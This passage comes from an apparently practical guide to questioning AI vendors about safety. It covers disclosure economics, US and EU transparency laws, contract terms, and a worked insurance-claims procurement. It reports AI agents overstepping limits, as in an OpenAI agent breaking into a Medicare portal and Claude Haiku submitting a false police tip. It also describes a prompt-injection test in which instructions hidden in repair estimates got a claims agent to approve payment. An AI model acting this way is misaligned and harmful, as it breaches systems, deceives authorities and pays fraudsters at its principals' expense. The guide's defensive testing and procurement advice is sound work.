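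| A business metric in place of a safety one | Staff spend 70% to 90% less time writing reports | How many reports contained a serious error, with and without the product? |
| A number without its test | "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" | How many questions did you use, who wrote them, what counted as correct, and can we see 20 failures? |
| Responsibility passed upstream | The vendor only integrates another company's model | What did you test on the finished product, and which of the developer's documents are you relying on? |
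| Confidentiality | Proprietary methods produced the training data | Can you show us the results in a meeting, or tell us who outside the company has seen them? |

Honest vendors give all of these answers too, especially when a salesperson fills in the form, so the reply to the follow-up matters more than the first answer. If the vendor comes back two days later with figures from its engineers, the buyer has lost little. If it only rewords its first answer, it probably doesn't have the figures or doesn't want to share them.

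Business metrics need particular care because they can improve for a bad reason. A product might save staff an hour on each report partly because they have stopped checking what it writes, so more errors get through.

Vendors can pass responsibility to the customer as well as to the model's developer. One wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case". That may be true, but a vendor with existing customers should be able to give results for those customers' use cases.

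Confidentiality is a better reason for withholding a method than for withholding a result. A competitor could copy a clever way of instructing a model, but it can't rebuild a product from the number of errors in a test. The competitor could still quote that number in its own sales pitch, so a vendor may reasonably want to share it only in private.

### How far a "yes" should move a buyer

Suppose a buyer asks a vendor whether it tests its product for safety before each release, and the vendor says yes. That answer is useful only to the extent that vendors who are careful about safety are more likely to give it than careless ones.

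The percentages in this section are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Say that 95% of careful vendors would answer yes, and so would 80% of careless ones, some because they count a quick trial as a test and others because they want the sale. With even odds at the start, the chance that this vendor is careful is:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54, or 54%

The answer has moved the buyer's belief by only four percentage points. Now suppose the vendor can produce an independent report that matches its claim, and that 60% of careful vendors but only 5% of careless ones have such a report. Starting again from even odds, the report alone gives:

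0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 0.92, or 92%

The report counts for more because few careless vendors could produce one. It counts for much less if careless vendors can find a lenient assessor. If 30% of them had a favourable report, the same calculation would give only 67%.

The starting odds also matter. If the buyer had thought only one vendor in five was careful, the "yes" would have raised the chance from 20% to 23%, and the report with the original percentages would have raised it to 75%.

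A buyer may learn little more from ten confident "yes" answers than from one if they all come from the same sales team, because a vendor willing to exaggerate once will probably do so throughout the form. If the ten answers were independent and each was as informative as the first, together they would raise the chance from 50% to 85%.

A buyer can use this reasoning without exact percentages by asking whether a careless vendor would have given the same answer. Almost any vendor could write that it takes safety seriously. Far fewer careless vendors would report that their chatbot was 79.5% accurate and had missed its target, because they would not have measured its accuracy or would not have admitted the result. But even strong evidence that a vendor is careful doesn't prove that its product is safe enough.

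### What silence reveals

Vendors sometimes leave a question blank. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued, in separate papers, that buyers should treat silence about quality as bad news.

Suppose five vendors have failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and each can prove its rate. If all of them stay silent, buyers expect the average, 3%, from each. The vendors with rates of 1% and 2% would look better if they published, so they do. Buyers then expect 4% from the remaining three, so the vendor with 3% publishes. Buyers now expect 4.5% from the last two, so the vendor with 4% publishes too. Buyers can then work out that the one silent vendor has a rate of 5%.

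People don't fully behave this way. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran experiments with a simple game in which one player had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts. But many of the other players were not suspicious enough of undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. The players with the information predicted the others' reactions correctly, on average, and how much they withheld depended closely on those predictions.

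Most AI buyers are in the position that made players too trusting. An organisation may buy only a few AI systems in a decade, and it rarely finds out what a vendor left off a form. An economics column on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

Buyers could also be too suspicious, because the theory rests on premises that often fail for AI vendors:

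- **The vendor knows its own result.** Some of the vendors that reported no performance figures may never have run a test. Their silence would then hide ignorance instead of a bad score, which is still a poor sign in a company that calls its product safe.
- **Buyers know that the vendor has the result.** A hospital can't tell from a blank space whether a vendor has measured errors for patients with strong accents. It can fix this by asking directly whether the vendor has done so.
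- **Buyers can verify what the vendor discloses.** In the theory a vendor can stay silent but can't lie. A real vendor can quote a high score from a test that nobody else has seen, or write something vague, so a poor product doesn't have to lead to silence.
- **Disclosure costs nothing.** A vendor may fear a public-records request, and publishing a list of working attacks would help attackers.
- **All buyers agree on what a good result is.** A high refusal rate might reassure a school but put off a hospital's poisons unit. A vendor that sells to both may prefer not to publish it.
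- **Buyers assume the worst about silence.** The experiments suggest that many don't, and then a vendor with a poor result gains by saying nothing.

How much a buyer should infer from a refusal to answer therefore depends on the question. A vendor can say how many cases it tested without exposing a trade secret. If 5% of careful vendors and 50% of careless ones would refuse to say, a refusal lowers the chance that the vendor is careful from 50% to 9%. Most vendors of either kind would probably refuse to share a list of working jailbreaks. If 90% of careful vendors and 95% of careless ones would refuse, a refusal lowers the chance only to 49%. These percentages are also illustrative, but in general a buyer learns most from questions that a careful vendor could answer with little effort or risk.

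How much a vendor's silence counts also depends on who is asking. The four companies that ignored the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026 owed nothing to a nonprofit that intended to grade them, but a vendor has less excuse for not answering a paying customer. Before counting a refusal as bad news, the buyer should offer a way around the vendor's stated reason, such as a private meeting where the buyer sees the results but keeps no copy. If the vendor turns that down too, confidentiality becomes a less convincing explanation for its silence.

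### A candid small vendor and a polished large one

Suppose a city housing office wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions. One vendor, with 12 employees, writes that its chatbot got 41 of 500 test questions wrong, that errors were twice as common in Spanish as in English, and that nobody outside the company has checked the results. A second vendor, with 4,000 employees, writes that its chatbot is "over 95% accurate", attaches an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and says the test details are confidential.

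The small vendor's error rate of 8.2% is more believable than the large vendor's claim of below 5%, because a company making up a number would probably choose a more flattering one. The small vendor's separate result for Spanish also suggests that somebody studied the failures. The large vendor may well have the better product, but many careless vendors could have written the same sentence, and its figure could come from a very easy test.

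The small vendor's candour doesn't make its chatbot safe. If some of the 41 wrong answers were about eviction deadlines, tenants who followed those answers could lose their homes. A vendor might also admit a modest weakness to gain trust and keep quiet about a worse one. The office should ask the vendor about something it didn't volunteer, such as whether one tenant could get the chatbot to reveal another's details.

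Neither vendor has offered an independent report on accuracy, and this should count more against the large one, which could easily afford one. Under the earlier illustrative figures, 40% of careful vendors and 95% of careless ones have no such report, so its absence lowers the chance that a vendor is careful from 50% to 30%. Among very small companies, perhaps 90% of careful vendors and 98% of careless ones have no report, so its absence would lower the chance only from 50% to 48%.

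The large vendor has advantages that candour can't replace. It probably has a full-time security team, and it is more likely to still be in business in three years. Its certificate is also some evidence, if the chatbot is within its scope.

The office can settle much of the question about accuracy by giving both chatbots the same 200 questions from real tenants, many of them in Spanish. The test would take a vendor very little effort, so a refusal would be a bad sign. If the large vendor's chatbot does much better, the office should choose it on accuracy, however vague the vendor's original answer was. If the two do about equally well, the small vendor's openness is useful because the office already knows that vendor's chatbot is weaker in Spanish and can send Spanish questions to its staff until the vendor improves it. The large vendor's chatbot may have a similar weakness, but the office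 would have to find it for itself.

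## Legal duties and contract terms behind the answers

A vendor can usually decline to answer a buyer's safety questions without breaking any law. But California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws that make the largest AI developers disclose some safety information. Most of it concerns catastrophes rather than the faults that worry an ordinary customer, and some of it goes only to regulators. For almost everything else, the buyer has to negotiate a contract term.

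### What California makes developers publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, shows what a buyer can find on such a company's website without asking.

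A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework that covers ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors and its response to incidents. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define the term. The law also does not require a list of the commitments that changed, so the silent revisions that Zhu counted can be lawful.

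The developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, and can include it in the system card. The report gives the model's intended uses, supported languages and general restrictions, so a French-speaking clinic can at least check whether it lists French. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

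SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluation of a model, so a developer that used no outside evaluators can meet the disclosure requirement by saying so. A developer that did use them doesn't have to say who paid them or what they were allowed to see. Some developers' voluntary pledges on outside evaluators go further than the law.

Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. A buyer has good reason to ask about an unexplained gap.

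SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its framework or if it misstates whether it does. This gives the word "will" in a policy more force than it had, but it also gives developers a reason to write "may" instead.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for these penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company just large enough to qualify. A customer can't use these provisions to recover its losses.

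The law also does not address most of the harms a buyer cares about. It defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which a model helps make a weapon, commits a serious crime without supervision, or escapes human control. Drug errors made by an AI scribe fall outside that definition, however many patients they affect.

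### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version, signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Buyers will therefore see few new documents. The main differences are that developers must report the most serious incidents to the state within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and that large developers must file a statement of their ownership and contact details. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the original version, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Customers can't sue under this law either.

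New York seems to be preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated team on 17 November and that developer registration has opened.

Illinois has gone further, with a law signed in July 2026 that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the auditor will report whether the developer substantially complied with the law and describe each failure. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Buyers will then have a yearly outside report that these developers cannot refuse to show them. The audits will cover compliance with the law and the developer's own framework, which does not establish that its models are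 safe.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the US think tank AEI, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a sensible argument for lawmakers, but transparency rules give buyers documents to interpret instead of a minimum standard to rely on. The laws also may not last, because the Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers. A buyer that depends on one of these duties should copy it into the contract so that it still binds the vendor if the law changes.

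### What the EU's regulator sees

The EU's AI Act sets duties for model developers, who can meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on severe risks. That part applies only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

Companies that sign this chapter send their safety frameworks to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, and report to it on how they assessed and reduced each model's risks. Every new version of a framework must come with a changelog explaining how and why it changed. Buyers have no right to see this material, though they could learn a lot from it, and EU confidentiality rules protect it. The Code requires companies to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the severe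 risks.

Buyers still benefit if the AI Office examines the reports closely. It gained the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's lead drafters had wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. If a vendor says that its model's developer "reports to the AI Office", the buyer can infer that the developer filed documents, but not that a regulator approved them.

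### What a vendor can demand from a developer

In the EU, a company that builds a product on someone else's model has stronger rights to information than the product's buyer. The AI Act requires the model's developer to give the company enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, and to meet the company's own legal duties. The required minimum includes permitted uses, the licence, and the type and origin of the training data, but not safety test results.

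The Code adds a procedure, which the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces. A developer that has signed the Code must publish contact details for requests and hand over its standard documentation. If a company needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the developer must answer its request within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The developer can still protect trade secrets. According to the law firm Freshfields, the company must explain why it needs the information. The Code encourages developers to make the information public but does not require it. Developers of most free, open-source models are exempt.

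Suppose a clinic in Munich asks its scribe vendor how well the underlying model handles German drug names, and the vendor replies that the developer won't say. The clinic can ask to see the vendor's request and the developer's reply. If the vendor never made a request, it can't blame the developer. The American vendors who told Kuehnert and colleagues that they couldn't find out about a model's training data had no such request procedure.

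Buyers will get more rights when the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, take effect. The maker of a CV-screening tool will have to give employers instructions that state its accuracy and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. But Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a 2026 amendment postponed most of these duties to 2 December 2027. Until then, employers have to negotiate for the figures. Mills adds that a buyer takes on the maker's duties if it puts its own name on someone else's system, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use.

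### Rules for public bodies and financial firms

Public purchasing rules mostly bind the agency, but a vendor that wants the sale has to help the agency meet them. Memorandum M-25-22, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, directs US federal agencies to write AI contracts that allow continued testing, protect against dependence on one vendor, and require notice before the vendor adds new AI features.

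A second memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, tells agencies that buy large language models to obtain at least a usage policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. It is meant to prevent ideological bias, so a vendor could supply all four without showing that its product is safe. The budget office can replace such memoranda at any time, so an agency should check for newer ones before drafting a contract.

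British government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about people, and they need the vendor's help to complete it. Under the Procurement Act 2023, public bodies must also set and publish at least three performance indicators for most contracts above £5 million. A health body could choose the rate of wrong drug names as one indicator, and would then have to publish the vendor's performance against it at least once a year. Neither rule requires a vendor to hand over its safety tests.

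The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to secure much stronger rights. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the vendor and to copy relevant documents. It must also provide for an exit with an adequate transition period. If an inspection would affect the vendor's other customers, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance.

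A bank would probably need these terms if it uses AI to decide on loans, but not if it uses AI to draft a staff newsletter. The bank should also check whether its rights extend to the model's developer, because the vendor may hold few records about the model. Buyers outside finance can't invoke DORA, but they can ask a vendor that serves EU banks for the audit terms it has already accepted.

### Six terms that turn an answer into a duty

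Without such rules to protect the buyer, a vendor's answers may have little legal force. Many contracts contain an "entire agreement" clause, under which the signed document replaces anything the two sides said earlier. The buyer should therefore attach the completed questionnaire to the contract. The table lists six terms to request, including this one, with the vendor's most likely objection to each and a compromise that keeps most of its value.

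| Term | Purpose | Usual objection | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor warrants that its answers are accurate | The buyer has a claim if an answer was false | "We can't vouch for another company's model" | The vendor vouches for its own product, and confirms that it has checked the developer's documents and knows of no error in them |
| Notice of changes to the model or policy | The buyer can retest before it relies on a changed product | "We update every week" | Notice only of listed changes, such as a new model version, a removed filter or a new tool |
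| Incident notice with a deadline | The buyer can limit the damage and warn people | "Early reports are often wrong" | A short first notice within 72 hours and a full report within 30 days |
| Access to test and audit reports | The buyer can read the reservations as well as the summary | "The reports are confidential" | A supervised reading session, or a letter from the assessor on scope and main findings |
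| A right to audit or test | The buyer can check an answer for itself | "We can't host an audit for every customer" | Tests from the buyer's own account, a shared audit with other customers, or an audit only after a serious incident |
| Exit | The buyer can leave if the product proves unsafe | "We priced this for three years" | Exit only for listed reasons, with a refund for unused months and help moving the data |

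A warranty is useful only for an answer that could be shown to be false. "We take safety seriously" would be almost impossible to disprove in court, but "The chatbot got 41 of 500 test questions wrong" can be checked. The buyer should therefore get a precise answer first and then ask the vendor to warrant it. The warranty should be dated and require the vendor to correct any answer that stops being true.

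A buyer may recover little money when a vendor breaks a warranty, because vendors usually cap their liability. If a false answer about security led to a leak that cost a clinic $400,000, and the cap was one year's fees of $24,000, the clinic could recover at most 6% of its loss. A buyer with enough bargaining power for only two of the six terms should probably choose incident notice and exit, because they let it stop using the product before the loss grows. A capped warranty would cover only a small part of the loss afterwards.

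The contract should list the changes that require notice, because a vendor and a buyer will disagree about what counts as "material". The list should include changes to the written policies the vendor cited in its answers. A developer covered by SB 53 can publish a changed framework up to 30 days after the change, and the vendor might not read it for months. The buyer can ask the vendor to send a marked-up copy of any new version within a set time after publication. This takes the vendor about an hour and ensures that someone there reads the policy.

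If the model's developer restricts benchmarking, the vendor should confirm in the contract that the buyer's tests are allowed. Many vendors will agree more readily if the buyer promises not to publish the results.

### Why notice needs a deadline

In two incidents in 2026, developers' AI agents caused trouble for public bodies, which learned of it months later. Neither body was affected as a customer, so a purchase contract would not have helped, but the delays show how long notice can take without an agreed deadline.

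On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it lacked the safeguards typical of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

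OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, but Australia's prime minister complained that the company had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and record the incident, then at least 29 more to report it. A duty to give notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the reporting time by about 26 days, but it would not have shortened the time taken to find and record the incident. A good clause therefore also sets how often the vendor must check its agents' records, for example weekly. It should also name the person who receives the notice, so that the message doesn't sit in a public inbox.

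In the other case, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case in October. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two months that Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". A more believable tip could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person during those two months.

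The state laws would probably not have shortened either delay. Their reporting duties cover incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, plus one category for models that deceive their developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The reports go to the state, not to the organisation affected, and California exempts them from public-records requests. The EU Code has a similar gap. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, its reporting deadlines did not cover the German wiki incident that OpenAI confirmed in September.

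OpenAI has since adopted its own deadlines, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). It will publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve third parties will take longer. People outside OpenAI most need to know about these cases, so a customer should not treat the policy as a substitute for a contractual deadline. Such cases may not be rare. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents.

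Vendors fairly object that an early notice may be wrong, or may reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it. They can deal with both problems by limiting the first notice to what they suspect, which of the buyer's systems or data may be affected, and what the buyer should switch off, and leaving the details for the full report.

Deadlines also add up along a supply chain. If the developer has 72 hours to tell the vendor about an incident, and the vendor has 72 hours to tell the buyer, the buyer may wait six days. The buyer can ask for one deadline that starts when the developer discovers the incident, but the vendor can safely accept this only if the developer has promised to tell the vendor in time to meet it.

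### Small buyers on standard terms

A clinic with three doctors will usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms. It probably won't get an audit, a higher liability cap or a warranty written for it. It can still get quite a lot:

- Large developers' frameworks and transparency reports are free to read. SB 53 also requires every frontier developer to publish a way for people to contact it, so the clinic can send the developer a question directly.
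- Data protection law provides some incident notice without negotiation. In the EU and UK, a vendor that handles personal data for a customer must report a breach to that customer without undue delay. In the United States, a vendor that handles patient records for a clinic must do so within 60 days at the latest. These rules cover leaked data, not wrong drug names.
- The clinic can email its questions before it buys, and keep the replies with a dated copy of the terms and policies. In many countries, a false statement that persuaded someone to buy can support a legal claim, although the contract may limit it.
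- A monthly subscription gives the clinic a way out that it doesn't have to negotiate. It may be worth paying more per month to avoid a three-year commitment.
- Standard terms differ, so the clinic can compare them as it compares prices. One vendor may promise notice of model changes to all its customers while another reserves the right to change anything at any time.
- A group of buyers can negotiate terms that none of them could get alone. Supply Ontario, for example, could have made its AI scribe vendors accept a deadline for reporting errors. The GovAI Coalition publishes a template vendor agreement that small agencies can adapt instead of drafting their own.

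## Running the conversation from first question to decision

A buyer learns more from its questions if it asks them in an order that lets each answer shape the next. Most purchases need eight steps:

1. Define the use and its worst plausible failures.
2. Read what the vendor and the model's developer have already published.
3. Send a short set of written questions.
4. Hold a meeting with someone who knows the tests.
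5. Follow up on weak answers, with a deadline.
6. Run a trial on the buyer's own cases.
7. Decide, and write down the conditions.
8. Set the dates and events that will reopen the questions.

An invented purchase shows how the steps fit together. A Pennsylvania home insurer that handles 30,000 claims a year, a tenth of them in Spanish, wanted to buy an AI agent to handle claims. A software firm with 60 employees had built the agent on a large developer's frontier model. The agent reads claim forms, photos and repair estimates, asks claimants for missing documents, and recommends payment or refusal. It can also pay claims of up to $2,000 itself. Real insurers are beginning to consider AI agents, according to the head of the industry body ACORD, whose views Blosfield (2026) reports in *Insurance AI's Next Test*.

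### The use and its worst failures

The insurer first had to decide whether to use an agent for this job at all. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* puts "Should we deploy this AI?" before any question about a particular vendor. The insurer concluded that an agent could speed up small claims, but a person would always have to approve a refusal.

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* recommends that people with different expertise list as many failures as they can, however unlikely. The insurer's team listed six:

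- The agent refuses or underpays valid claims, perhaps more often for some customers than for others.
- A fraudster hides instructions in a repair estimate, and the agent pays.
- The agent sends one claimant's details to another.
- It pays more than its limit allows.
- A new model version makes it worse, and nobody notices.
- The model becomes unavailable in the week after a major storm, when claims triple.

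A claims handler suggested the storm, which a security specialist might well have missed.

The team then worked out how much a failure could cost. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC suggests measuring an agent's exposure by the financial actions it can take and the maximum value and speed of its transactions. The insurer's agent could pay up to $2,000 at a time, with no daily limit. If fraudsters found a weakness and submitted 100 claims over a weekend, the insurer could lose $200,000. A cap of $20,000 a day would limit the loss to $40,000, even if the vendor was wrong about the model.

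Before seeing any results, the insurer also wrote down what it would accept. The agent had to make no more mistakes than the insurer's own staff in both English and Spanish, measured separately. It could not pay anyone unsupervised if it had followed hidden instructions in a test.

### What the standard questionnaires ask

One employee spent a day reading the public documents. The developer's framework covered weapons and hacking but not uses like insurance claims. Its system card reported how often hidden instructions had misled the model. The vendor's website mentioned a SOC 2 report and "97% accuracy". The insurer could therefore skip some questions and make others more specific.

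It could also have sent one of the standard questionnaires that many buyers use. AI-CAIQ is the Cloud Security Alliance's form for AI services, which vendors complete as part of the STAR for AI programme. The SIG, whose full version is called SIG Core, comes from Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for managing supplier risk. EDUCAUSE, a US association for technology in higher education, publishes HECVAT, a free form for universities.

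| | AI-CAIQ v1.1 | SIG Core | HECVAT 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 320 questions | Several hundred questions in about twenty subject areas | 321 questions, some only for certain products |
| Data protection and security | Most of the form, which builds on the alliance's general cloud controls | Most of the subject areas | 69 questions on privacy and many more on security |
| Safety policy | Processes for dealing with hostile inputs, model failure and the limits on agents | One subject area on AI | 32 questions on AI, including risk policies and whether the vendor can quickly switch AI features off |
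| Evidence | A section for justifying answers | A separate assessment of the vendor's controls, at three depths | Explanations for both "yes" and "no" answers about AI |
| Verification | Asks about yearly independent audits, but the vendor answers for itself | The form is not a certification | The vendor answers for itself and sends the form to the buyer |

All three are more useful for data protection and security than for AI safety. Of the 247 controls behind AI-CAIQ, 13 belong to a domain called Model Security (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). Controls in other domains also deal with AI, so AI's real share is higher than 5%. But many of the questions are about whether a process exists, such as "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" (Cloud Security Alliance, *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1*, 2026). A vendor could truthfully answer yes without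 ever having counted its product's errors.

HECVAT now covers AI in more depth than its earlier versions did, though only 10% of its questions are about AI. According to *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), a guide by SaltyCloud, which sells software for handling the form, vendors must explain whether customers' data influences the model and whether a person approves high-impact actions. The second question would have been useful to the insurer.

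The SIG is harder to judge from outside because Shared Assessments licenses the questions. Rescana, a supplier-risk company, describes AI as one of the SIG's roughly twenty subject areas. Mitratech's *SIG 2026* reports that the latest edition made AI governance a standard requirement without adding a new subject area. Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* emphasises a new reference to the management standard ISO/IEC 42001.

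None of these forms replaces reading a developer's frontier safety framework. Work on extending the controls behind AI-CAIQ to catastrophic risks began only in June 2026. The CSAI Foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex* schedules pilot audits for 2027 and completion for December of that year.

A completed questionnaire also falls short of what the Cloud Security Alliance itself recommends. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tells customers to support a vendor's security assurances with certificates, audits or outside assessments "rather than self-attestation", and not to rely solely on the vendor's audits.

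The best way to use a standard form is to accept one the vendor has already completed, rely on it for the data protection and security questions, and add a page of questions about safety. The insurer did this with the vendor's AI-CAIQ.

### Six questions and a meeting

Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) is a good model for that extra page. It has only 18 questions, and each comes with a weak and a strong sample answer, so the vendor can see how much detail the university expects. The ACLU's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) gives vendors boxes for "yes", "no" and "not applicable", with space for comments. Boxes are quicker to complete but make it easier for vendors to leave out the figures.

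Even a strong answer can need a follow-up question. In one of Purdue's examples, staff tried to trick a chatbot into revealing salary data and succeeded twice in ten attempts. The developers then changed its instructions "to fix this before release". The answer includes no second test, and even ten attempts without a leak would be weak evidence that the fix worked.

The insurer sent six questions. The table gives the vendor's first answers and what the insurer learned by following up.

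| Question | First written answer | Follow-up | What the insurer learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model does the agent run on, and what have you changed? | "A leading frontier model, customised for insurance" | What is the full version name, and did you test that version? | It was a fixed version, the same one as in the tests. The vendor had added instructions and tools but had not fine-tuned it. |
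| How often does it refuse or underpay a valid claim? | "The agent is 97% accurate" | How many claims did you test, of what kind, and who decided what was correct? | It agreed with another insurer's staff on 1,940 of 2,000 car claims, all in English. |
| Can a claimant's document change what the agent does? | "The model has industry-leading protection" | Have you tested the finished agent with hidden instructions? | The vendor had relied on the developer's results for the model alone. |
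| What can it do without approval? | "A human is always in the loop" | Who approves a payment of $1,500? | Nobody does. Only claims above $2,000 wait for a person. |
| Who outside your company has checked it? | "We are SOC 2 compliant" | Did anyone test the agent's decisions? | The audit covered the agent's data controls, and no outsider had tested its decisions. |
| What do you test before an update? | "Updates are seamless" | What result would stop one? | The vendor reruns the 2,000 claims and stops if agreement falls below 95%. It had records for the last four updates. |

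Most of the useful information came out in a 90-minute meeting. The vendor's salesperson repeated that a person was always in the loop, but the engineer who had built the payment tool explained that small payments went through without human review. The salesperson was thinking of large claims, and neither was trying to mislead the insurer. Purdue warns vendors that a phrase like "human in the loop" needs "a specific role, control, or evidence behind" it.

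The vendor should bring the engineer who ran the tests and someone with the authority to promise a change. The salesperson can attend, but the buyer should put technical questions to the engineer. If the vendor can't bring anyone who knows the tests, the buyer should ask who ran them.

The insurer brought its head of claims, who would be responsible for the results, and a handler who knew how claims go wrong. It also brought a security specialist and an analyst who could read test results. A buyer without such an analyst could hire one for a day. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) is meant for teams as varied as cybersecurity, supply chain and business continuity, but a meeting with all of them would leave little time for answers. Other departments can contribute questions beforehand.

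The next day, the insurer emailed its notes to the vendor and asked for corrections within a week, which put every spoken answer in writing. It gave the vendor ten working days to answer the remaining questions. If an answer is still vague after a second request, the buyer should record the claim as unsupported and plan its use of the product as though the claim were false, which usually works better than sending a third email.

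### The insurer's own trial

The vendor's 97% figure measured how often the agent agreed with another company's staff, who also make mistakes. To see how the agent would do on its own claims, the insurer gave it 600 closed home claims with personal details removed. The agent could not pay or contact anyone. Two senior handlers reviewed each claim without knowing which decision came from the agent and which from the original handler.

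| Language | Claims | Agent's errors | Original handlers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 450 | 6 (1.3%) | 14 (3.1%) |
| Spanish | 150 | 9 (6.0%) | 4 (2.7%) |
| Both | 600 | 15 (2.5%) | 18 (3.0%) |

Overall, the agent did slightly better than the staff, but on the Spanish claims it made 9 errors to the staff's 4. With only 150 Spanish claims, that difference could be due to chance. The agent had still failed the rule that the insurer set beforehand, and the vendor had no Spanish results of its own.

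A security contractor then hid instructions in 60 repair estimates, telling the agent to approve the claim. Two of them worked. At that rate, a fraudster who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 49% chance of succeeding at least once.

The developer had reported good results against such attacks in its system card, but it had tested the model without the vendor's instructions and payment tool.

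### A grid with one row per claim

The insurer recorded what it learned in a grid. Each row covers one safety claim, and the last column lists what the insurer still doesn't know or what the vendor still has to fix.

| Claim | Coverage | Evidence | Verifier | Scope | Date | Open gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its decisions are as good as a handler's | Vendor's rule stops updates below 95% agreement | 15 errors in 600 claims, against 18 by staff | Insurer | Home claims in English and Spanish | November 2026 | Too many errors in Spanish |
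| Hidden instructions don't affect it | None in the vendor's policy | 2 of 60 attacks worked | Insurer's contractor | Finished agent, with payments simulated | November 2026 | Vendor must fix and retest |
| It stays within its payment limit | Written list of permissions | No breach in 40 attempts | Insurer | Test account | October 2026 | Repeat in the live account |
| It keeps claimants' data secure | Vendor's security policy | SOC 2 Type 2 report with one exception | Accounting firm | Agent's data controls, without the model's host | Year to June 2026 | Host's own report |
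| The vendor tests every update | Vendor's written release policy | Records of four updates | Nobody outside the vendor | Accuracy on English car claims only | October 2026 | Add Spanish claims and hidden instructions |
| The model's severe risks are under control | Developer's framework, for weapons and hacking | System card | Outside evaluator, for hacking only | Same model version, before the vendor's additions | August 2026 | No outside check on weapons |

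The grid also makes it easier to see when a vendor's strong evidence supports a different claim from the one in question. For example, the security row lists an independent verifier and a recent date, but that evidence doesn't fill the gap in the row on hidden instructions.

Many buyers would turn such a grid into a total score. If the insurer had given each row up to five points, an agent with five perfect rows and a zero for hidden instructions would have scored 25 out of 30, or 83%. That score looks good, but the agent might pay fraudsters. Ontario's scoring of AI scribes had the same fault, since a vendor could pass with no points for accuracy.

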